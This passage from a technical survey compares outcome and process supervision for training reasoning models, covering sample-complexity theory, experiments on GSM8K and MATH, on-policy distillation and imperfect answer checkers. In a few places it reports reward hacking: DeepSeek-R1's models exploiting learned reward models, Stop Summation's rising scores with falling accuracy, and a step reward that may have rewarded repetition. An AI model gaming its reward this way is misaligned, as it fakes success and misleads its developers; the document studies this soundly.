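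Jia and colleagues rule this out with their change of trajectory measure lemma. If f(τ) is the total error of the fitted rewards on a solution τ, then the average of f(τ)² under the new model is at most about H³·C_sa times its average in the data, up to logarithmic factors.

The reason is that, given a state, the steps before it and the steps after it are independent, so the variance of the total error is the sum of the variances of the errors before and after the state. If the state appears often in the data and the total error is almost always close to zero, both variances must be small. The error is then nearly the same on every common route into the state, and nearly the opposite on every common route out. These errors also cancel for a new model that passes through the state, whichever routes it takes. States for which this fails are rare in the data, and the new model visits them at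 most C_sa times as often as they appear there.

### What the equivalence requires

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors polynomial in the number of steps, H. They suggest that any performance gap between the two in experiments comes from the training algorithms rather than a lack of information in the scores.

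The result applies to a fixed dataset with good coverage of every model that training might produce, though a more cautious training method needs good coverage only of the best model. The result also assumes that the class of candidate reward functions contains the true one and that the final score is a sum of step rewards.

The coverage condition is hard for language models to meet. If every token is an action, the state is the whole text so far, so two solutions that diverge never share a state again. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, C_sa is then essentially the same as C_traj. Step grades don't solve this problem, because in the worst case any learner needs on the order of C_sa/ε² solutions, with or without them. The two kinds of supervision remain equivalent in this analysis, but both may need a number of solutions that is exponential in the solution length.

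### Turning an answer checker into a step grader

A learner that can restart a model in the middle of a solution has another way to get step scores. It lets some model μ complete the partial solution many times and checks the answers. Suppose 40 of 100 completions succeed from the point just before a step, and 70 of 100 from the point just after it. The success rate before the step estimates the *value* V of the state, the rate after it estimates the step's *Q-value*, and the difference, 0.3, estimates the step's *advantage*:

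A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any model μ can serve as step rewards. With these rewards, the average total reward of a model π equals its average score minus the average score of μ. Since the average score of μ is fixed, the model with the highest average total reward also has the highest average score.

In a written solution, each step fully determines the next state, so the advantage of a step is the change in value it produces. Over the whole solution, these changes add up to the final result minus the starting value, and the starting value depends only on the prompt.

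Adding up Q-values instead counts expected future reward again at every intermediate state, which can mislead the learner. Jia and colleagues give a two-step example. The first step earns no reward and leads to state b or state c. The second step scores either 1 or 0 from b, and either 2/3 or 1/2 from c. The model μ would go to b, but it always picks the lower-scoring second step from either state.

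| Route, with the best finish | True score | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner rewarded with Q-values goes through c and loses a third of the possible score. According to Jia and colleagues, published methods for grading steps automatically have used both quantities.

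The theorem holds even if μ is a poor model, but in practice such a model gives little guidance. If μ never reaches the right answer from an unfinished solution, all values are zero until the answer appears, and only a last step that produces the right answer has a positive advantage. This is equivalent to outcome supervision. Good estimates also require checking many completions. With 100 completions per state, an estimated advantage is typically off by about 7 percentage points when success rates are near one half, and grading a ten-step solution takes about 1,000 completions.

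### When the learner collects its own data

In RLVR, the model writes its own training data, so there is no guarantee in advance that the data will cover the right steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that without that guarantee, fitting step rewards and then training on them can fail permanently.

In their example, a solution has a first step followed by one of two finishes, which can be labelled A and B. Two reward functions are possible:

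| | First step | Finish A | Finish B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner that has only tried B has observed only totals of 0.39, which fit both rows. If it adopts the wrong rewards, it estimates that B is the better finish, keeps choosing B, and never observes the 0.40 that would correct the estimate. The loss is only 0.01, but it persists however much more data the learner collects. Step rewards would have ruled out the wrong row after the first attempt.

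The remedy of Chen and colleagues is to choose the reward function and the estimate of future scores together, and to favour the pair that promises the most among those that fit the data. The true rewards promise 0.40, so the learner eventually tries A. The number of attempts is of order

C_cov · d · H³ / ε²,

up to logarithms, where d measures the complexity of the learner's function classes. C_cov is the *coverability* of the problem, which is the C_sa of the best dataset anyone could assemble to cover all candidate models at once. This is within about a factor of H of a comparable method that sees step rewards. Both methods assume that the function classes are rich enough to represent the true values and the intermediate estimates.

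Chen and colleagues also construct a problem with only two steps in which step rewards have an exponential advantage. The learner picks a vector a from a long list of vectors of length one in d dimensions. One of them, v, is the hidden target, and the dot product a·v measures how close the choice is to it. The average rewards are

- (1 + a·v + bonus)/3 for the first step and
- (1 − a·v)/3 for the second,

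where the bonus is positive only if a = v.

With step rewards, the second reward shows how close each choice was, so the learner finds a good choice after about d²/ε² attempts. An outcome learner sees only the total, where a·v cancels. Every wrong vector scores 2/3 on average and only v scores more, so this learner has to try the vectors on the list more or less one at a time. The list can be exponentially long in d. With the paper's parameters and d = 100, it can have 1.5⁵⁰ entries, or about 640 million, while d² is 10,000.

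### The exact price with fixed data

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, return to fixed datasets and measure the polynomial gap precisely. They let each step reward range from 0 to 1, so a total can be as large as H. With outcome scores, their method needs about

H⁴ · C_sa / ε²

solutions, up to logarithms, and they prove that no method can improve on H⁴/ε² in the worst case. In the same units, the bound of Jia and colleagues grows with H⁵. For step rewards, Ren and Xie cite a rate of H³/ε², so the price of outcome supervision is one extra factor of H. On 20-step solutions, that means about 20 times as many solutions.

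Ren and Xie's hard case is a simple chain with two actions per step, good coverage and nothing to learn about how one state leads to another. The extra factor therefore comes only from compressing H rewards into one number. They also show that the leading dependence on H stays the same if the learner sees only which of two solutions someone preferred.

The extra factor applies only to the number of solutions. Each solution needs H step grades under process supervision, so at these rates both learners need about H⁴/ε² individual judgements. An outcome learner must generate more solutions, but each of its judgements is a final check, which usually takes less work than grading a step.

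*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a slightly smaller gap, of order n/ln n, for chains of n steps that meet a non-redundancy condition. For 20-step chains, it reports that process supervision was 6.7 times as efficient, which matches 20/ln 20.

### When one wrong step spoils the answer

Adding up step rewards is a questionable model of reasoning, because one invalid step breaks a proof even if the other 99 are valid. *The Critical Horizon* notes that a model with 99% accuracy per step gets an average of 99 steps right out of 100, but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. The paper also used an automatic rule to rate the steps of 50 model-written solutions to GSM8K problems. In eight of them, at least 80% of the steps passed but the final answer was wrong. The rule couldn't detect errors in setting up the problem, so this result illustrates the mismatch between step scores and final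 answers but doesn't measure how common it is.

Ren and Xie prove that the equivalence can fail completely when a solution counts only if every step succeeds. Outcome learners may then need on the order of 2^H solutions, even though C_sa is at most 2. In a combination lock with H steps, for example, each step has two options, one of them correct, and the data consist of random attempts. Nearly all attempts fail, and the outcome score doesn't show which steps were wrong. At 30 steps, the theorem implies that a learner needs more than 268 million solutions to bring the expected loss below 1/8. With step grades, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination, because a failing grade on one option means that the other is correct.

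Other ways of combining steps are less damaging. Ren and Xie show that the number of solutions stays polynomial if different step rewards produce clearly different outcomes and the planning method preserves those differences. In practice, a learner can also assign credit without summing over steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a reward model on final-answer correctness alone, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step.

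### Why early steps are the hardest to judge

*The Critical Horizon* derives a different exponential limit, which depends on how far a step is from the end of the solution. It assumes that a summary of the solution so far, such as whether it is on track, determines how the rest is likely to go. Differences in this summary shrink with each later step, because some good solutions go wrong and some bad ones recover. The last summary determines the outcome, and the learner judges a step only by comparing outcomes, so earlier steps are harder to judge.

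Let Δ² measure how strongly a good and a bad version of a step differ in the summaries they produce right afterwards. If each later step preserves at most a fraction η of this difference, then judging a step with k steps still to come takes on the order of

1 / (η^k · Δ²)

outcomes. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and every step switches it from one to the other with probability 5%. Then η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. With Δ² = 1, judging a step 50 steps before the end takes about 38,000 outcomes, and judging one 100 steps before the end takes about 1.4 billion.

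With n outcomes, the learner can judge steps up to about ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps from the end, a distance called the *critical horizon*. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 steps for η = 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps at η = 0.9.

In a simulation with η = 0.7 and 1,000 outcomes for each version of a step, a simple test identified the right version 89% of the time one step from the end. Its accuracy fell to chance at about 23 steps from the end, close to the predicted limit of 26. The simulated chains were built to meet the assumptions. The paper's experiments with a language model didn't measure η, so the horizon of real reasoning models is unknown.

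Even sparse step grades solve the problem, because each one restarts the decay. In a 50-step process with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 outcomes, the horizon is about 48 steps, so one check in the middle brings every step within it. Evenly spaced checks work best when every step blurs the signal equally. To keep the number of outcomes polynomial in the number of steps H, the number of checks has to grow at least in proportion to H/log H, which is only a logarithmic factor below one per step.

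*The Critical Horizon* also argues that sampling more completions from each starting point helps little, because their outcomes are correlated. On GSM8K, the correlation was about 0.49, which made 16 completions equivalent to about two independent ones. But this correlation probably reflects differences in difficulty between problems. Independent samples from one fixed partial solution have uncorrelated outcomes, so the argument doesn't apply to estimating an advantage from repeated completions.

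### Why the results don't contradict one another

The polynomial bound of Jia and colleagues depends on C_sa and assumes that the step scores sum to the solution's score. Each exponential example arises because C_sa is large, this assumption fails, or both.

In the hidden-vector problem, every choice leads to its own state. If the list has N vectors, even a dataset spread evenly over all of them has C_sa = N, so Jia and colleagues' bound is also exponential in d. So is C_cov in Chen and colleagues' positive result. Step rewards do better than these bounds because their simple dependence on a·v, which the total hides, lets the learner draw conclusions about vectors it has never tried.

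The combination lock has good coverage, but its score is a product rather than a sum. The score becomes a sum if the last step receives the whole reward and the state records whether all earlier steps were correct. But a perfect model then always takes the correct last step after making no earlier errors, while random data contain this only once in 2^H attempts. C_sa therefore rises from 2 to 2^H, and the coverage term brings back the exponential dependence on H.

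*The Critical Horizon* says the result of Jia and colleagues does not cover its setting, because concentrability there grows exponentially with the number of steps. It also requires a verdict on a particular step, whereas Jia and colleagues need accurate total scores. If later steps almost completely blur the effect of an early step, that step barely changes the current model's chance of success, so misjudging it does little harm for now. The early step becomes important once the later steps are reliable, but then η is closer to 1 and outcomes give more information about that step.

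How well outcome scores work for a reasoning model therefore depends a lot on how often its attempts succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 12% of 20-step problems, so C_traj for a perfect model is only about 8, and even the direct argument for outcome scores gives a modest bound. On 200-step problems, the multiplicative barrier means that almost all outcome scores would record failures, while step grades would still show that 90% of the steps were right.

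## What have experiments found when they compared outcome and process supervision?

Some experiments have found process supervision much better than outcome supervision, and others have found almost no difference. The studies often compare different things. Process supervision means demonstrations in some papers and grades for each step in others, and some researchers train the model that writes the solutions while others train only a reward model that picks among finished solutions. According to the theoretical equivalence result, any gap comes from the training method, but the result's conditions rarely hold for language models, so it can't predict what these experiments should find.

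### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in 2022, using GSM8K and the same 70-billion-parameter starting model throughout. They trained one version on the dataset's written solutions. They gave another version five worked examples in its prompt and otherwise supervised it only by checking its final answers. This version generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with correct answers, repeating the process for up to five rounds.

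The researchers also trained two reward models to choose among 96 attempts at each test problem. The outcome reward model learned from answer checks. The process reward model started from the outcome model's parameters and then learned from 9,856 human grades of individual steps in 1,560 solutions.

In the table, "trace error" is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step.

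| Training of the model | How it picks an answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Demonstrations | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Demonstrations | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Answer checks | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

When final answers were chosen by majority vote, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same number of right answers, but the model trained on answer checks reasoned worse. Asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and got the correct 12. The size of this gap is uncertain, because raters judged only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% rate of reasoning errors would be 7.9% if both raters had to see an error, and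 31.7% if one was enough.

The step grades lowered the final-answer error only from 14.8% to 14.1%, or about nine of the 1,319 test problems. Most of the improvement in reasoning came from the outcome reward model, although it was trained without step grades. Its scores agreed with human step grades 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

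Using the outcome reward model's scores as the reward also lowered trace error. A model that started with only the five examples had a trace error of 5.5% when trained this way, compared with 12.4% when trained with direct answer checks. The study's lowest final-answer error, 12.7%, came from training on demonstrations and then against the outcome reward model. Using the process reward model instead gave 12.9%.

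These comparisons held only the starting model constant. A demonstration supplies hundreds of tokens per problem, while an answer label supplies one to four. But the model trained on answers had to generate about 680,000 solutions per round, and the model trained on demonstrations didn't have to generate any.

### Harder problems and more step grades

Lightman and colleagues used models built on GPT-4 and a harder benchmark, MATH, which consists of competition problems. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used each reward model to select the solution it scored highest. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that generated the solutions. The process reward model, trained on the 800,000 step labels, selected a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process model's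 lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

These figures measure how well a reward model recognises good solutions, not how much a model improves by training on its scores. Unlike a fixed model, a model trained with reinforcement learning changes in response to the reward model and may learn to make errors that the reward model overlooks.

The two reward models had also learned from different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and consisted of random solutions, while the human labellers had graded mostly wrong ones. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, with the large process reward model in place of the human graders. They compared three kinds of feedback:

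- a grade for each step, up to the first mistake
- one verdict on the whole solution, from the same grader
- a check of the final answer

Grading each step gave the best results at every dataset size, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Judging the solution as a whole came second, noticeably ahead of checking the final answer.

The advantage of step grades therefore depends on the outcome baseline. Comparing them with a verdict on the whole solution isolates the value of knowing where the mistake is. The gap is larger when they are compared with the answer check, because the answer check also accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues prefer the first comparison because they think MATH exaggerates the harm from such solutions. The second seems more relevant to a developer deciding what to pay for, because a verdict on the whole solution still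 requires a grader to read the reasoning.

The choice of solutions to grade also mattered in their experiments. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the researchers filled 80% of the training set with the wrong-answer solutions it had rated highest. Using machine grades rather than human ones, they estimate that this made step grading about 2.6 times as data-efficient as it was with random solutions. The method needs an answer checker to identify the wrong answers, so, like AutoTune, it uses cheap checks to direct the expensive feedback.

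On 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model was right on 72.9%, the outcome reward model on 63.8% and a majority vote on 61.3%. The outcome model did worse than the majority vote on all three Advanced Placement exams (calculus, chemistry and physics).

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the GSM8K study mainly to scale. In their small experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. Process supervision did better when they used equally large amounts of both.

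### Step grades from answer checks

Paying people to grade each step is too expensive for most developers, so later researchers graded steps automatically by having a model complete each partial solution many times and checking the final answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, had a 7-billion-parameter model finish each partial solution eight times. They marked a step as good if at least one of the eight completions reached the right answer. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way without human graders. If a solution has six steps on average, that takes about 21 million completions.

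Their reward model was better than an outcome reward model at picking one of 256 solutions. With three different models writing the solutions, the advantage was 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 4.1 on MATH. They also used both reward models for reinforcement learning:

| Starting model | Test | Before | Outcome reward model | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
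| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The starting models were the same for both rewards, but the step labels took far more computation. The outcome condition also used a trained reward model instead of checking the answers directly. The table therefore does not show how step rewards compare with an exact answer checker, which RLVR uses.

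Labels from completions are noisy, especially on hard problems. Suppose a step is labeled correct if at least one of eight completions from it reaches the right answer. If a step is wrong but 10% of completions still reach the right answer, it has a 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, chance of being labeled correct. A correct step in a problem so hard that only 10% of completions succeed has a 43% chance of being labeled wrong.

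In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on labels from completions, from a larger language model that judged each step, and from the human graders of Lightman and colleagues. They tested how well each model found the first error in a solution, using an F1 score that combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. They also measured how often each model picked a right answer out of eight, averaged over seven benchmarks.

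| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human graders | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| None (majority vote) | – | – | 66.2% |

The first two rows use the same solutions, so they differ only in the labels. The human labels cover a different, smaller set of solutions, but the model trained on them was the best at detecting errors by a wide margin. On the hardest of the four error-detection benchmarks, it scored 44.3, while the model trained on completions scored 19.8.

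The order reverses in the last column, although the differences are small and no reward model beat a simple majority vote. Zhang and colleagues explain that picking the best of eight solutions gives credit for a right answer even when the reasoning is bad, so a reward model that scores bad reasoning highly can still do well on this test. They also found that many process reward models gave their lowest score to the step with the final answer, which means they were partly judging outcomes. Since most earlier studies, including that of Lightman and colleagues, measured reward models by the answers they picked, those studies may have understated how much reward models learn about reasoning from step grades.

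Step grades also seem to transfer poorly to other subjects. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared an outcome reward model with one that had step labels for mathematics and only final labels for other tasks. It reports that the model with step labels did consistently better on mathematics problems. On science questions and programming, which model did better depended on the size of the reward model.

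### Cheaper ways to get step grades

A developer can reduce the number of completions by looking only for the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes an earlier method, OmegaPRM, that does this by binary search. OmegaPRM tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of the half that contains the error, and so on, so a 16-step solution takes about four tests instead of 16. *SCAN* (2025) still lists heavy computation and label noise as the two main problems of the approach.

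Another method needs no completions. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) defines the reward of a solution y as

log( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref a fixed reference model. Training adjusts π_θ so that this quantity is high for solutions with right answers and low for the others. The logarithm of a solution's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the same formula gives a separate score to every token. A reward model that learned from outcomes this way beat the paper's baselines on MATH. Adding the step labels of Wang and colleagues brought no further improvement.

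Reinforcement learning can also produce a step grader from outcomes alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Only that prediction earns a reward, but checking the steps carefully improves the prediction, so training reinforces careful checking. With just 3,200 solutions labelled as right or wrong, the model reached an F1 score of 85.2 on ProcessBench, the test of finding first errors that Zhang and colleagues used. They got 56.5 from human labels, but the newer work started with a model that could already reason at length before answering, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

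### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

*DeepSeek-R1* describes process reward models among the laboratory's unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

1. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Machine labels may be too poor, and human labels don't scale.
3. A learned reward model leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model in training finds ways to score well without solving the problem. Retraining the reward model to prevent this costs more computation and complicates the system.

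DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It gave no figures and added that such methods might still work. The third reason applies equally to learned outcome reward models, which DeepSeek also avoided for reasoning tasks. Its experience therefore supports using fixed rules over learned reward models as much as it supports rewarding outcomes over steps.

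In *Stop Summation* (2025), researchers trained a model on a process reward model's scores. Training collapsed after 25 updates when they added up the step scores, but stayed stable for more than 200 when they used approximately the lowest step score instead. After about 270 updates, however, the reward model's scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. Adding outcome supervision, by supplying correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems, reduced this reward hacking and raised the average benchmark score from 49.3 to 53.3.

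*VeriGate* (2026) similarly describes answer rewards as reliable but uninformative about individual steps, and learned step grades as informative but easy to exploit. It aims to add the information from step grades while keeping the reliability of answer rewards.

### Exact rewards for steps

Developers can reward steps without a learned model if they already have a correct solution to compare them with. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using five mixtures of process and outcome rewards. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the dataset's written solution. The outcome reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. All runs used the same starting model, number of updates and number of attempts per problem.

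| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The ten-point gap between the first and last rows is about five standard errors for a test of this size, so the choice of test problems can't explain it. Differences between training runs might explain some of the gap. They might also explain why a small weight on steps did worse than none, a result that Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals.

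The experiment held data and computation equal, but the process reward used more information, since it had a full demonstration for every problem and the outcome reward had only one number. The process reward also largely covers the outcome, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer. The result shows that comparing steps with a demonstration can work much better than checking the answer alone, at least for a very small model on easy problems. It doesn't show whether grading steps without demonstrations would do the same.

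Better accuracy also came with worse reasoning. The paper's abstract says the process reward produced more valid steps, but its measurements on 45 test questions suggest the opposite. Only 22% of the traces from the model trained purely on steps were logically sound, compared with 40% for the model trained on answers and 56% for the untrained model. The mixture with a weight of 0.9 on steps did best, at 60%. The model trained purely on steps wrote long solutions and sometimes repeated itself. The reward may have encouraged this, since a solution with two matching steps out of three scores 2/3, but repeating both matching steps could raise its score to 4/5. A length penalty affected only solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference.

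*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the same kind of weight on logical reasoning tasks. When only answers were rewarded, the model did worse on abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of given facts, than it had before reinforcement learning. A weight of 0.2 on matching the correct trace was enough to reverse the decline. This held for both training mixtures tested.

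There is much less evidence for agents, which act over many steps in software or the physical world. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025) compares the two methods for models that use a search engine while answering questions. It lists sparse rewards, unstable training and high computing requirements as weaknesses of outcome supervision, and describes process-supervised reinforcement learning for such agents as unexplored until then. Step grades from completions are also harder to obtain for agents. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a robot can't return at will to an earlier state and try again many times. An agent that has sent an email can't go back either, unless it is practising in a simulation.

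### Demonstrations or reinforcement learning for a smaller model

DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with imitation of its finished model. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters for more than 10,000 updates on mathematics, programming and science problems, with no demonstrations. It fine-tuned another Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these results for a single attempt per problem:

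| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

DeepSeek concluded that small models need enormous computing power to learn from answer checks and may still not match distillation. It compared models of the same size but did not equalise the data or computation, and it did not count the computation used to train the teacher. Because the teacher had learned largely from answer checks, the result supports using outcome supervision on a large model and then training smaller models on its demonstrations.

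Poor coverage may explain the gap, since demonstrations supply traces that the small model would almost never write itself. DeepSeek's other attempts are consistent with this explanation. Early reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and their longer responses became repetitive. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did learn, reaching 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen had tuned to follow instructions.

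With a strong starting model, training with answer checks worked better than training on a small set of demonstrations. DeepSeek's large base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems before reinforcement learning and 77.9% after. The same base model reached 59.0% after fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations, and 74.0% after further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek chose those demonstrations for their readable, conversational style, and attributes the lower 59.0% score to their small number.

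A developer can also use demonstrations as starting points for reinforcement learning. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a model most of a correct solution and rewarded it only for the final answer. On the cookie problem, the model would first see everything up to "96 cookies" and do only the last division. Later it would start from "8 dozen", and finally from the question alone. Each stage adds a short stretch to what the model can already finish, so it doesn't have to find the whole trace by luck.

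This sequence was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the model tended to lose earlier skills when the stage changed. Mixing starting points of all lengths worked better. Across eight reasoning tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 4.1 points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning and 5.4 more than with fine-tuning alone. All three methods used the same starting model and demonstrations, though fine-tuning used less computation. The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning therefore comes from using the demonstrations a second time.

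### Feedback on every token

Much of the work from 2026 uses *on-policy distillation*, which gives feedback that lies between demonstrations and step grades. As *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines it, the learner writes a trace, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point. Training moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's. Like a step grade, this feedback applies to the learner's own trace, but it also shows what to write instead.

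For a token y that the learner wrote after the text c, a common version of the signal is

log π_T(y | c) − log π_θ(y | c),

where π_T is the teacher and π_θ the learner. If the learner writes "8 × 10" on the cookie problem, having given "10" a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gives it 0.01, the signal is ln(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1. This is a strong push away from the mistake at exactly the right token.

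Ordinary distillation lacks this correction. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that a learner trained only on the teacher's traces gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, so its errors compound. On-policy distillation addresses this, but it requires a stronger teacher whose token probabilities are available, and often there isn't one.

*DiffGate* (2026) points out that the teacher's probabilities also don't directly measure whether the final answer is right. Once the learner has written "80 cookies", a good teacher may give "80 ÷ 16 = 5" a high probability because it follows from the text so far. An answer checker would reject the final 5, but standard RLVR would then penalize every token in the trace equally.

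*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) combines outcome and process supervision by using answer checks to decide when to trust the teacher. This guards against teachers that favour plausible but wrong solutions, or that give low probability to a correct solution because they would have solved the problem differently. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens per response, the method scored 2.9 points more than on-policy distillation without a checker. With longer responses, it scored 8.2 points more than the student before training. The first figure measures the gain from adding a checker to a teacher's feedback, whereas a developer who already uses RLVR has a checker and would need to know the gain from adding the teacher.

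*Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes two other methods, RLSD and RLCSD, in which the checker determines whether training makes a trace more or less likely, and the teacher determines how much each token's probability changes. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. As the teacher, it is also given information the student doesn't have, such as a reference solution or the error message from a failed program. It can therefore predict the same trace better, so a stronger model isn't needed.

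## What happens when the answer checker makes mistakes?

The exponential reduction in the number of demonstrations depends on a checker that is never wrong. Rajaraman and colleagues consider this a natural assumption for mathematics and programming, but list imperfect checking as an important open problem.

Real checkers make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is passing a wrong answer, such as 5 on the cookie problem. A *false rejection* is failing a right answer, such as "6 cookies" because the stored answer is "6".

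### What the errors do to targeted demonstrations

The calculations in this part are illustrations, not published results. They assume that the learner attempts each prompt once and asks the teacher for a demonstration whenever the checker rejects the answer.

If the checker accepts wrong answers, the learner may never request the demonstrations that would correct them. Take again the 100 equally rare prompts that make up 4% of the distribution, where a demonstration for one doesn't help with the others. Suppose the checker accepts any answer to 25 of them, and the model gets all 25 wrong. The learner never requests demonstrations for those prompts, so its error stays at 1% however many it gets for other prompts, even though the checker's verdicts would put the error at zero. In practice, a demonstration for one prompt may also fix related ones, so some of these errors could disappear by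 luck. Requesting demonstrations for randomly chosen prompts avoids this problem, and 300 of them would include at least one of the 25 prompts about 95% of the time.

False rejections waste demonstrations on problems the model has already solved. Let e be the model's true error and b the share of right answers that the checker rejects. Without false acceptances, the share of demonstrations that go to real failures is

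e / (e + (1 − e)·b).

With a true error of 1% and 5% false rejections, the checker correctly rejects the answers to 1% of prompts and wrongly rejects those to another 4.95%. Only about 17% of the demonstrations then go to real failures, and the share falls as the model improves:

| True error | Share going to real failures | Demonstrations per real failure | The same without a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
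| 10% | 69% | 1.4 | 10 |
| 1% | 17% | 6 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 51 | 1,000 |

The checker still reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but by at most a factor of 1/b, which is 20 here. The reduction is no longer exponential, because the number of demonstrations needed per real failure eventually grows in proportion to 1/e, as it does without a checker.

The same happens to the halving method. With a perfect checker and a million candidate models, it needed 20 demonstrations and at most 12,700 checks to reach an error of 1%. If the checker rejects 5% of right answers, those checks can trigger about 635 more demonstrations, or about 6,350 at a target error of 0.1%. Without a checker, the formula for finite classes gives about 1,700 demonstrations for an error of 1% and 17,000 for 0.1%, so the halving method can still need nearly two-fifths as many in either case.

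AutoTune may be less affected by some false rejections, because it counts how many earlier models solved a prompt instead of relying on one verdict. If the checker had an independent 5% chance of rejecting each right answer, a prompt that 20 models had solved would still show about 19 successes, and the filter would rarely select it. But if the checker rejects every right answer to a prompt, the count stays at zero. AutoTune would then use demonstrations on that prompt in the early rounds and drop it later.

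### Random and systematic errors

The distinction between random and systematic errors matters throughout the research on imperfect checkers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on the prompt or on features of the model's response, such as the answer's format.

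Repeated checks can remove random errors. In the example with 5% false rejections, the learner could check each rejected answer twice more and request a demonstration only if all three checks fail. This would cut the false-rejection rate to about 0.01%, and 99% of demonstrations would go to real failures. This rule also makes random false acceptances more common, because a wrong answer gets three chances to pass.

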